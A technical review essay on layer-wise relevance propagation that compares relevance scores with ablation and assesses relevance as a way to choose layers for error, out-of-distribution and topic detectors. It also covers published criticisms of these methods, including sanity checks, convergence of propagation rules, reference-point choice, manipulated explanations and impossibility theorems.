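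A third difficulty is that the effects of removing several blocks don't add up. In the earlier example of two copying blocks, removing either lowers the output by 2, but removing both lowers it by 3 instead of 4. The mismatch can be much larger when blocks are redundant. Suppose that two blocks each add 3 to the same neuron, which starts at 0, and that the next step caps the neuron's value at 3. The output is 3 with one or both blocks and 0 with neither. Testing the blocks one at a time gives each a score of 0, so someone who ranked them only once would remove both. LRP passes relevance through the cap unchanged and assigns 1.5 to each block. This overstates the effect of removing one block, but it does indicate that removing both would change the output.

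A disagreement between relevance and ablation can therefore mean that the attribution is wrong, or that ablation is a poor measure of what the block does in the intact network. Reducing the block's output gradually, rather than all at once, can help distinguish the two. Under LRP-0 in a ReLU network, cutting the output by 1% should lower the logit by about 1% of the branch relevance. If this prediction holds for small cuts but fails for large ones, the relevance describes the intact network correctly, and the disagreement comes from how the network responds to a large change. If it fails even for small cuts, the propagation rule is the first thing to suspect. But some rules depart from the gradient on purpose. In the example with the cap, a 1% cut has no effect, yet a relevance of 1.5 is a reasonable way to share the credit.

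The relevance ranking and the removal test should also measure the same quantity. Relevance usually divides up a single logit, while pruning studies mostly report accuracy. A block that raises every logit by 5 has high relevance for the chosen answer, but removing it changes no answers. Propagating relevance from the difference between two logits avoids this mismatch, as does measuring how far the explained logit falls after each removal.

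Ablation is enough to show whether a block can be deleted if the network will then be used as it is, even if compensation or unfamiliar activations explain the result. Those explanations matter more to someone who wants to know what the intact network relies on. That person should try several replacements for the block's output, such as zero, the average output and the output from another prompt, before concluding that the relevance scores are wrong.

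## Whether relevant layers are the best ones for a detector to read

One can test a pruning score by pruning the network and measuring how much worse it performs. A detector, however, only reads the network's activations, so the best layers for it are those whose activations separate the inputs it should flag from the rest. The whole prediction can depend on a layer whose activations don't separate these inputs.

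Suppose a network labels a photograph of a ship as an aeroplane because of a large patch of blue. Starting from the logit for "aeroplane", LRP gives high relevance to the neurons that responded to the blue. In a layer where these neurons dominate, the photograph may look much like a correctly classified picture of an aeroplane, so a detector reading that layer would miss the mistake. The detector would do better with a layer where the evidence for "ship" is still visible, even if that evidence has little relevance because later layers don't use it.

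### Detectors that use LRP

There seems to be no published detector that uses LRP relevance to select whole layers, and so no comparison of this method with random selection or an exhaustive search. *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors* (Aketi, Panda and Roy, 2020) describes the closest match, an error detector that uses LRP to select what to read within a layer.

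This detector reads two hidden layers of an image network. At each layer, it has a small linear classifier for every class, which reads only the channels with the highest average relevance for that class. If the two layers predict different classes, the detector reports a possible error. If they predict the same class with high confidence, the network stops early and returns that class, which saves computation.

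Aketi and colleagues chose the two layers by trying different depths on validation data, looking for a pair that caught 40–50% of errors while rejecting only 5–10% of correct predictions. For VGG-16, this gave layers 7 and 8 on a dataset with ten classes, and layers 9 and 10 on one with 100. The layers just before the output were not useful because their decisions largely matched the output's. These layers are often narrow, so ranking by mean relevance per neuron could easily put them first.

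According to Aketi and colleagues, a classifier that read all of a layer's channels was no better at detecting errors than one that read only the channels chosen by relevance. This gives some support to choosing channels by relevance, although they report no comparison with random channels. The detector as a whole caught 44–51% of errors in four tests. Flagging predictions with a low softmax probability caught 51–66% at the same rate of false alarms, but did not reduce computation as the detector did.

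*NERO* applies LRP-0 to only the last hidden layer to recognise unfamiliar medical images. For each training class, it averages the pattern of relevance across the layer's neurons. For a new image, it measures the distance to the nearest class average, adds a term for the relevance that the biases absorb, and multiplies the result by the total activation of the least relevant neurons. The reasoning is that the most relevant neurons specialise in familiar features, so the others may respond to new ones. Neurons with low relevance within a layer can therefore still be useful to a detector.

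NERO starts from all the network's predictions at once, but it is unclear what values it uses for them. If it used logits, they would cancel with the denominators in LRP-0. Each neuron's relevance would then be its activation times a fixed number, and the biases would absorb the same total for every image. But the paper reports that the bias term helps to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, so the starting values are presumably probabilities or something else.

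The tests used two sets of images from inside the digestive tract, with healthy anatomy as the familiar classes and mostly signs of disease as the unfamiliar ones. On the first set, NERO had the lowest false positive rate of 11 methods at the standard threshold. Its rate was 28.8% with a convolutional network (the next best was 35.4%) and 19.0% with a transformer (the next best was 21.9%). On the harder second set, it came second with the convolutional network and first with the transformer, but its false positive rates were about 75%. These results show that relevance patterns can help a detector, but the tests computed them only at the last hidden layer, so we can't tell whether another layer would work better.

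### Reading nearly every layer

A detector can largely avoid choosing layers by reading most of the network. Capelli and colleagues do this without LRP. In VGG-16, they read 13 layers, all except the first three convolutional layers. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, they read both fully connected layers in each block and the final classification layer, 25 in total.

At each layer, their method compresses the activations, assigns them to clusters, and uses the clusters to estimate the probability of each class. It then maps how these estimates change through the network, compares the map with the typical one for the predicted class, and treats a poor match as a warning.

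The table compares this method with using the highest softmax probability alone. Each number is an AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen problem input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | VGG-16, hidden layers | VGG-16, softmax | ViT-B/16, hidden layers | ViT-B/16, softmax |
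|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar images of places | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar images of house numbers | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CW attack | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PGD attack | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

CW and PGD both make small changes to an image to cause a misclassification. Under CW, the wrong answer has a low softmax probability, which a detector can use to catch the mistake. PGD produces wrong answers with high probability, so the hidden layers become much more useful. The value of reading them therefore depends on which mistakes the detector is meant to catch, and a relevance ranking computed from normal images cannot account for that.

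Capelli and colleagues do not compare their selection with random layers, smaller sets or an exhaustive search. A smaller set could save a lot of time, because the method adds 2.8 times VGG-16's own running time, mostly for compressing activations. Their design would also make a comparison easy, because there are only 286 ways to choose three of the 13 layers, and one could compute each layer's class estimates once and reuse them for every set. One could then see how the three layers ranked highest by an LRP-based score compare with the other 285 sets.

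### Choosing layers by accuracy or entropy

The most direct method is to choose the layers that make the detector most accurate. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) describes an early example, SelfChecker, which infers a class from each hidden layer and checks whether the layers agree with the network's final answer. Some layers can be misleading, so SelfChecker uses validation data to choose a separate combination of layers for each class, aiming for the most accurate alarms. Its confidence in an answer is the share of the chosen layers that agree with it. If it uses four layers for the digit 6 and only one gives a 6, the confidence is 25%.

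This requires validation examples of the network's mistakes, and an accurate network may make very few mistakes in some classes. People who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs have a bigger problem, because they may not know what those inputs will look like.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, choose layers using only familiar images, without labels. They mainly study CLIP, a model that can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". If no phrase matches well, the picture may be unfamiliar. They compute this matching score at several layers and average the results. To choose the layers, they sort the average scores for the familiar images into bins and compute the entropy

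H = −Σ p_b log(p_b)

where p_b is the share of images in bin b. If four bins hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the images, the entropy is 0.94. If each holds 25%, it is 1.39. They choose the combination of layers with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that tightly grouped scores for familiar images leave unfamiliar ones easier to separate. The assumption can fail: a layer that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of 0 and detect nothing. Always including the last layer gives some protection against this.

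They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images and measured what share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. Across four sets of unfamiliar images, this share averaged 42.3% with the last layer alone and 30.7% with the chosen layers. Using the chosen layers lowered the share from 57.3% to 25.5% for textures but raised it from 37.4% to 45.6% for one collection of scenes.

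They also found that the last layer was usually the best single layer but that combinations of three to six layers did better, so ranking layers separately can miss a good set. They report that choosing layers at random "performs similarly on average", although the results varied widely between draws. A relevance ranking that beats only the last layer may therefore be no better than a random choice of layers.

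### When the best layers depend on the input

In a follow-up study, *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) dropped the fixed set of layers. They first used the test labels to find which of CLIP's layers best separated each image from the familiar ones. For one version of CLIP, early and middle layers were often useful, especially for textures, while the useful layers for images of scenes were spread more evenly across depths. Late layers mattered more in a version that divides images into larger patches.

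They then trained a small network, called a router, to choose a set of layers for each image. They trained it on four familiar images per class and about 5,000 web images of other things. They used the web images only to train the router's choice of layers, and the detector's score still came from CLIP. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images accepted, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

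| How the layers were chosen | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 45.6% |
| One fixed set, chosen using the web images | 34.6% |
| For each image, the set with the highest score | 28.9% |
| For each image, the trained router | 18.9% |
| For each image, using the correct answer | 7.1% |

All five methods used the same layer scores, so their results differ because of how they select layers. The last row is a limit that no real detector could reach, and it probably overstates what better selection could achieve. Each set includes the last layer and has at most nine layers, so a model with 12 layers has 1,981 possible sets. If the selection can use the fact that an image is unfamiliar, it can often find a set that gives a suitable score by luck.

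The gap between 34.6% and 18.9% is more informative, and it is a problem for averaged relevance, because averaging LRP scores over familiar images also gives one fixed set of layers. One could instead compute relevance and choose the layers for each new image, but this would require a backward pass every time the detector runs.

### Attribution within and across layers

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether attribution shows which layers a detector relies on. Its monitors label the topic of each token as a language model writes. A company could use one to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice.

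The monitors read features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept, which makes them easier to interpret than individual neurons. Mallagundla and Patel used the last ten layers of two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each layer had a dictionary of 16,384 features, and most of their monitors read about 150 of them per layer. They compared several ways to choose the features, including:

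- **Summation:** keep the features with the largest total activation.
- **F-statistic:** keep the features whose average activation differs most between topics, relative to how much it varies within a topic.
- **Group lasso:** train a linear probe to recognise the topics, with a penalty that drives out features it can do without.

The researchers trained three kinds of detector on synthetic conversations covering seven business topics. To find out which layers a trained detector relied on, they set all the features from one layer to zero and measured how much worse the predicted labels became, a method called knockout. They scored the labels by overlap, which for each topic is the number of tokens that have the topic in both the predicted and the true labels, divided by the number that have it in either.

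They also computed gradient times input for the detector's logit for the correct topic. Because this explains the detector's output, it should be a better guide to which layers are useful to the detector than LRP relevance computed for the language model's next-word prediction.

Attribution ranked features well within a layer. In the layer with the largest knockout effect, zeroing the ten features with the highest attribution reduced overlap by 0.1 to 10.3 percentage points, while zeroing the ten lowest never reduced it by more than 0.16 points. Zeroing the top ten caused the larger reduction in all 18 combinations of model, detector and selection method.

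Attribution was less dependable for comparing layers. Each layer's share was the sum of its features' absolute contributions, so a layer with large activations could get a large share even if the detector hardly depended on it. Summation made this worse because it picks the features with the largest activations. Mallagundla and Patel therefore ranked the layers by knockout.

A layer can get most of the attribution even when its contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a detector adds up contributions from individual features, and two features from layer A contribute 50 and −48 to the logit, while two from layer B contribute 3 and 2. Zeroing layer A lowers the logit by 2, and zeroing layer B lowers it by 5. But the absolute contributions sum to 98 for layer A and 5 for layer B, so layer A gets 95% of the attribution.

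Large activations can cause this problem because training doesn't necessarily give those features correspondingly small weights. The problem is presumably smaller within a layer, because the features there are on a more similar scale. In the example, summing the signed contributions would give 2 and 5, which matches the knockouts. The weakness is therefore clearest for the absolute total, and the study doesn't test whether signed branch relevance has the same problem.

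The knockout results also show that the most important layer depends on which features the detector reads. The table gives the overlap lost, in percentage points, when the researchers zeroed the most important layer. The last column is for detectors that read the models' activations directly.

| Model and detector | Summation | F-statistic | Group lasso | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, recurrent | 10.8 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
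| Gemma 3 1B, convolutional | 2.7 | 7.1 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transformer | 15.1 | 5.7 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, recurrent | 32.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, convolutional | 7.9 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, transformer | 10.0 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 4.4 |

In the larger model, the recurrent detector depended heavily on layer 29 when features were selected by summation, but on no single layer when they were selected by the F-statistic. In the smaller model, the detectors relied mostly on late layers with summation, but all three relied mostly on layer 16, the earliest of the ten, with group lasso. The language model stayed the same within each comparison, so no single ranking of its layers could match both patterns.

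Knockout also has limits as a way to choose layers. For the recurrent detector with F-statistic features on the larger model, the losses from zeroing each of the ten layers in turn add up to only 4.2 points, but zeroing all ten together would leave the detector with no input. The small individual losses suggest that the layers hold overlapping information, but they don't show which two or three to keep. Finding out would require retraining the detector on smaller sets of layers, and testing earlier layers as well.

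If the main goal is a smaller detector, choosing features may work better than choosing layers. On the larger model, detectors that read raw activations took 25,600 numbers per token and had 7.6 to 20.7 million parameters, while those that read about 1,500 selected features had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters. With F-statistic features, the recurrent and transformer detectors were about as accurate as with raw activations, and the convolutional one was 2 points less accurate. The saving is smaller than it looks because computing the features still requires activations from all ten layers.

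*ScopeSAE* offers some evidence that attribution can help choose layers for a purpose other than explaining the output. For each token, it multiplies the activations in each layer by their gradients, sums the signed products, and selects the layer with the highest total. A sparse autoencoder trained on the selected activations found 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for one trained on a single fixed layer. This result does not show that the selected layers are better for detecting errors or unwanted content.

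ScopeSAE also tries to correct for differences in gradient size between layers. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the layers' scores and divides by their standard deviation. This cannot change which layer ranks highest, because it shifts and scales all the scores for a token in the same way. If large gradients favour certain layers, they still favour them after the correction.

### Choosing layers to fine-tune

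LoRA, a common method of adapting a model to a new task, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, usually in every layer. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) use ablation to choose a few layers before training starts. They zero the output of each attention layer and each fully connected network in turn, and measure how much the probability of the model's preferred token changes. Across five set-ups, the layer scores correlated with the layers' contributions after fine-tuning at 0.630 to 0.893. In one comparison on a model with 28 layers, training additions in only the eight highest-scoring layers gave an average accuracy of 59.1% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 56.9% for training them in every layer. The layers need to be chosen again for each task, because in a smaller model the top seven layers for two datasets had an average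 overlap of only 39.5% (shared layers divided by all layers in either set). Branch relevance estimates a similar ablation effect, so it might produce a similar ranking, but it would save little time because the ablations took only 20 to 62 seconds with 30 example inputs.

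## Objections to relevance as a measure of contribution

A relevance ranking can differ from one based on ablations or detectors because the methods measure different things. Some critics argue that relevance can fail to explain even the output score, which is what it is meant to explain. Most of them were considering heatmaps, and not all of their objections apply to layers in the same way.

### Relevance that ignores the later layers

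The top layers of a classifier determine which class gets the highest score, so an explanation of that score should depend on their weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either test cannot be explaining what the network learned.

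Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed the test because its heatmaps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. Plain gradients passed. Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, gave a mixed result. Its heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, and ranking the pixels by absolute value gave much the same order as before. But when the signs were included, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

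Layer scores based on absolute values could therefore reflect the input and the architecture more than the trained weights. The same test can check for this by randomising all the weights, ranking the layers again, and comparing the two orders. If they match, the ranking gives no information about what the network learned. The mean relevance per neuron under the positive-only rule would fail this test in a plain network without leakage, because it ranks the layers by width whatever the weights are.

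In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP's rules on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images. In one test they randomised the weights. In another they kept the network unchanged and explained a random class instead of the correct one, then compared the two heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The positive-only rule produced almost the same heatmap for both classes, with an index very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the methods that passed.

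The small network from earlier shows how this happens. Suppose one unit of relevance starts at either g₁ or g₂, the two neurons in the upper hidden layer.

| Rule and starting point | Relevance of h₁ and h₂ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only, from g₁ | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Positive-only, from g₂ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP-0, from g₁ | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| LRP-0, from g₂ | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |

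Under the positive-only rule, the shares a neuron passes down are never negative and add up to 1. The pattern of relevance in a layer is therefore a weighted average of the patterns the neurons above would produce on their own. Neuron h₁ splits its relevance equally between the inputs and h₂ passes all of its relevance to x₂, so every result lies between these two patterns. The two starting points do not overlap, but their patterns differ by only 0.2 after one step and 0.1 after two. LRP-0 has negative shares, which can keep the patterns apart or push them further apart.

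In matrix terms, each layer's shares form a non-negative matrix with one column for each upper neuron, and passing relevance through several layers multiplies these matrices. When all the columns of the product point in the same direction, the product has rank one. The relevance at the bottom then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its size can change. Heatmaps are usually rescaled before viewing, which removes the difference in size too.

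Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if their neurons pass relevance to entirely different inputs. Distant positions in a convolutional layer share no inputs, so relevance patterns converge more slowly across an image than in a fully connected layer.

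Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the researchers also measured how far convergence goes in practice. They propagated pairs of random relevance vectors down from the top of the network and computed how similar the results were at lower layers.

| Rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Positive-only | Converged fastest, and almost completely even in a network with six layers |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Converged |
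| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Converged considerably on ResNet-50 but less on VGG-16 |
| Composite (LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, alpha-beta below) | Converged once the alpha-beta rule took over |
| LRP-0 | Did not converge |

With the composite scheme on VGG-16, the top layers could still strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but they could not change the details within a region. On ResNet-50, even the composite scheme did not solve the problem. The study did not cover the gamma rule, but with a large γ that rule is nearly the same as the positive-only rule, so it probably converges as well.

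If the pattern of relevance that reaches a block from above no longer depends on the class being explained, neither does the block's share of the total relevance. Rankings computed from the logits for "cat" and "ship" on the same pictures may then put all the lower blocks in the same order. This is easy to check by computing both rankings and finding the depth below which they agree.

Rankings can still differ between images, because the shares depend on the activations. This may be why the positive-only rule has worked well for pruning networks down to a few classes even though it fails these tests. The reference images came from the classes the network had to keep, so the activations alone could show which filters those classes used.

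### The reply to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in tests that randomise a network's weights from the top down. But in tests that replace the most relevant patches of an image with blurred copies, the same methods were clearly better than gradient-based ones at finding the patches the prediction depended on. The comparison used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images.

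The similarity index used to measure sensitivity to the weights gives noisy heatmaps better scores. It includes the covariance between the two heatmaps being compared, which is zero on average if they consist of unrelated random numbers. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect sensitivity score. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may explain some of their apparent advantage.

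The other reason is that a network with random top layers still has a lot in common with the original. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the grass affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By the paper's theorem, when both groups make positive contributions, the chance that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one is at most about 3%.

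Residual connections preserve even more of the original output after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a correct explanation should have stayed similar too. They then used LRP to separate the relevance that went through the randomised layer, which changed a lot, from the relevance that went around it, which hardly changed. This is encouraging for branch relevance, because it responded to the weights of the block it was supposed to measure even though the complete heatmap barely changed.

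They do not dispute that randomising the weights should affect an explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether there is any effect, but that the size of the effect should not decide which of two methods is better. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the test's results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to remove the confounding factors.

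The reply is convincing about randomised weights, but it does not answer the rank-one argument. Explaining "dog" instead of "cat" does not change the network, and noise cannot make two heatmaps more alike. Good results with blurred patches do not refute the argument either, because most ImageNet pictures contain one main object, and a method that highlights this object for every class will usually find the right patches.

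Later evidence also supports the criticism. Arras, Osman and Samek reported in 2022 that the positive-only rule was good at locating the right object when a network answered questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a similar network and compared 1,000 of its heatmaps. Changing the question changed the heatmap, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question did not. They suggest that the question affects the activations in the layers that process the question and image together, so the heatmap can locate the right object without depending on the answer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a similar view of the whole family of methods, arguing that their heatmaps represent the input information a decision uses and are not scores for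 the inputs.

### The free choice of reference points

Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to give the propagation rules a mathematical basis by deriving them from a reference point for each neuron. Montavon and colleagues described the choice of this point as the method's free variable. For a whole image, they suggested that a good reference point is one that removes the object from the picture, but hidden layers have no obvious equivalent.

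The choice of reference point matters even for a single neuron. For example, the neuron h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Its output reaches zero wherever the two inputs are equal, so many reference points are possible.

| Reference point | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 2 | LRP-0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | Positive-only |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nearest reference point |
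| (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | None in common use |

Any reference point (c, c) gives x₁ a relevance of c − 1 and x₂ a relevance of 2 − c. These add up to 1 for any c, so every way of dividing the neuron's relevance between x₁ and x₂ satisfies conservation and can be justified by some reference point.

Sixt and Landgraf show that the problem remains when the decomposition continues through many layers. If the reference points stay the same for all nearby inputs, the result is the gradient times the distance from the reference point, so going layer by layer adds nothing. If the reference points move with the input, their rate of change enters the formula for the layer below, and a suitable choice of reference points can produce any explanation.

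They also found that the usual rules break one of the theory's conditions. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the reference point is in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is the same at both points and all the way between them. They tested four rules on 1,000 inputs to a small network with random weights, and each rule sometimes failed to meet this condition. With the gamma rule and γ = 1, only 38.7% of the reference points had the same gradient as the input. For 13.85%, the network's output was the same at both points, so there was no difference to explain. The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, and larger networks have many more linear regions.

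The choice of reference point also determines how much relevance a block gets, which weakens the case for ranking blocks in particular. Suppose a residual connection carries 3, the block adds 1, and their sum has a relevance of 4. If the reference point is 0 for both, the connection gets 3 and the block gets 1. If it is 3 for the connection and −3 for the block, the reference values still sum to zero, but the block gets all 4. Deep Taylor decomposition does not determine which reference point is right.

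The criticism shows that this theory is not a reason to trust the ranking, but it does not show that any rule ranks layers badly. LRP-0 can be justified separately, as a first-order estimate of the effect of ablation. The positive-only rule has no separate justification, so the case for using it on layers depends on experiments.

### No ground truth for choosing a rule

If theory does not single out a rule, it would help to compare the rules with a known answer. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) come close to this by using a system with known equations, Lorenz-63, which is a simple, chaotic, three-variable model of a heated fluid. They trained a small ReLU network to predict its variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They could also calculate, from the equations alone, exactly how each variable affects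 the others over that time.

Because no single answer was right for every method, the test used one reference for gradients, one for gradient times input and LRP, and one for methods that compare an input with a chosen baseline. Each kind of method agreed best with its own reference. For methods other than the positive-only rule, the sizes of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The test can therefore show whether a method matches its own definition, but not which definition to choose.

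The choice of propagation rule can matter a lot. The epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, while the positive-only rule had a correlation of 0.68, or 0.50 without the signs. Higgs and colleagues describe a setup that used the positive-only rule at one layer and the epsilon rule everywhere else. They point out that in physics the opposing influences are often as important as the supporting ones, and the positive-only rule leaves them out. It would also leave out the contribution of a block that mainly lowers a score.

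An explanation can disagree with the system's equations and still describe the network correctly. Agreement was often worst in the calm regions of the system, where the network's forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well even if it has learned the wrong relationships, and a correct explanation of that network would then disagree with the equations.

Researchers can also test LRP against known answers by planting spurious correlations in the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, clustered LRP heatmaps to identify which images contained such a misleading feature. This worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. The clustering may have contributed to these failures as much as LRP did, but relevance can contain the right information in a form that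 is hard to find.

Neither study tests hidden layers, and the Lorenz equations have no layers to compare with. One could build a network with blocks whose roles are known, such as blocks that copy their input, cancel one another or do nothing, and then train the rest of the network around them. Even then, someone would have to decide whether a redundant block should get zero or half the credit.

Another response is to look for a rule that leaves fewer choices. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) argue that LRP-0 divides by numbers close to zero and that the other rules need tuning for each dataset. Their rule divides by the number of inputs instead of by the sum of the contributions, so it has nothing to tune. But it conserves relevance only up to a multiplying factor. This factor doesn't affect a heatmap, which shows one layer at a time, but anyone comparing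 layers would have to work it out for each one.

The network's weights are another source of uncertainty, since training on slightly different data would have produced slightly different weights. To study how much this could affect relevance, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (*How Much Can I Trust You?*, 2020) switched off random neurons to produce 100 variants of VGG-16 and ran LRP on each. In a picture of a castle, ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to a lamppost, but the lamppost's relevance ranged from negative to positive across the variants. The castle's relevance was much more consistent. Using the fifth percentile of each pixel's relevance across the variants identified the most important pixels more accurately than ordinary LRP did.

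The same procedure would work for layers, by ranking them in each variant and counting how often one ranks above another. This complements resampling the inputs, which cannot measure uncertainty about the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices, including modified propagation rules, which is another reason to name the rule used at every layer.

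### Inputs altered to change the explanation

Someone may also make an explanation misleading on purpose. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues raised the problem of inputs altered to change the explanation but not the output. Sixt and Landgraf list this paper among several on manipulating heatmaps, and Adebayo and colleagues mention two earlier attacks.

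Such attacks are possible because the output at one point does not determine the gradient there. Suppose block A writes a number u, block B writes a number v, and the output is the larger of the two. A ReLU network can compute this as ReLU(u − v) + v.

| | u | v | Output | A's relevance under LRP-0 | B's relevance under LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
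| Altered input | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |

A change of 0.01 moves all the relevance from one block to the other without changing the output. Summing over many neurons therefore does not by itself make layer scores reliable.

One possible reply is that sudden changes can be correct. Higgs and colleagues make this point about physical systems near a tipping point, where an explanation that never changed abruptly would be wrong. In the example, the output does follow u before the change and v after it. But zeroing block A would lower the original output by only 0.01, so a relevance of 1.01 would mislead someone deciding which block to remove.

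Averaging protects a fixed ranking to some extent against altered inputs. Suppose each input's scores are absolute shares, which lie between 0 and 1, and layer A leads layer B by 0.05 on average over 256 inputs. Altering one input can reduce the lead by at most 2/256, so an attacker would need to alter at least seven inputs to reverse the order. Someone who chooses the reference set could do this easily, but an outsider who controls fewer than seven inputs could not.

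If a detector uses relevance to choose different layers for each new input, an attacker could keep the network's answer wrong while shifting the relevance towards layers where the input looks normal. Whether this works in practice would depend on how well the attacker knows the network, and there seems to be no published test of it. Still, a detector meant to catch deliberate attacks is safer with a fixed set of layers, or with a method of choosing them that has been tested against attackers who know how it works.

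A developer can also alter the network itself. Sixt and colleagues cite work in which researchers slightly changed a network's architecture and could then manipulate its heatmaps as they liked, although the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, not LRP. An outside auditor who receives both a model and its relevance ranking from the developer would need to run ablations as well, because splitting neurons can change many layer scores without changing any output.

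### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at certain questions. One such question is whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. The theorem has three main premises:

1. The method is complete: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs.
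2. The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
3. The possible models are varied enough to include functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere.

A further technical condition requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are complete and linear. Under these conditions, the rate of correct "yes" answers plus the rate of correct "no" answers cannot exceed 1 in the worst case, which is no better than ignoring the attributions and flipping a coin.

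The proof uses completeness, which makes an attribution depend on the output at the baseline, even when the baseline is far from the input. Suppose that two networks each have one input with a value of 1, that the baseline is 0, and that both outputs at 1 are 5 and rising. If the first network's output at 0 is 2, its attribution is 5 − 2 = 3. If the second network's output at 0 is 9, its attribution is 5 − 9 = −4. The two networks can behave identically for all inputs near 1, so neither the sign nor the size of the attribution shows whether the output is rising there.

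At first sight, LRP looks like a target, because conservation resembles completeness. Checking the premises gives a different answer.

| Rule and network | Complete | Linear | Models varied enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, no biases | Yes, for a baseline of zero | Yes | No |
| LRP-0, with biases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positive-only, with biases | No | No | Yes |

In a bias-free ReLU network, an input of zero always gives an output of zero, so conservation and completeness are the same. But doubling the input always doubles the output, so if the network has one positive input, the slope near that input determines the output at every value down to zero, and the network in the example could not exist. Adding biases makes it possible, but the biases absorb some of the relevance. Redistributing their share among the inputs would not restore completeness, because the total relevance would equal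 the whole output instead of its difference from the output at the baseline. For a network that outputs 5 for every input, the total would be 5, while completeness requires 0.

The positive-only rule also breaks linearity. For the function x₁ − x₂ with inputs of 2 and 1, it gives x₁ the whole output of 1, but linearity requires 2, which is what x₁ gets when the function is x₁ alone. The rule does not fit the theorem's definition of an attribution method, because it can assign different relevances to two networks that compute the same function.

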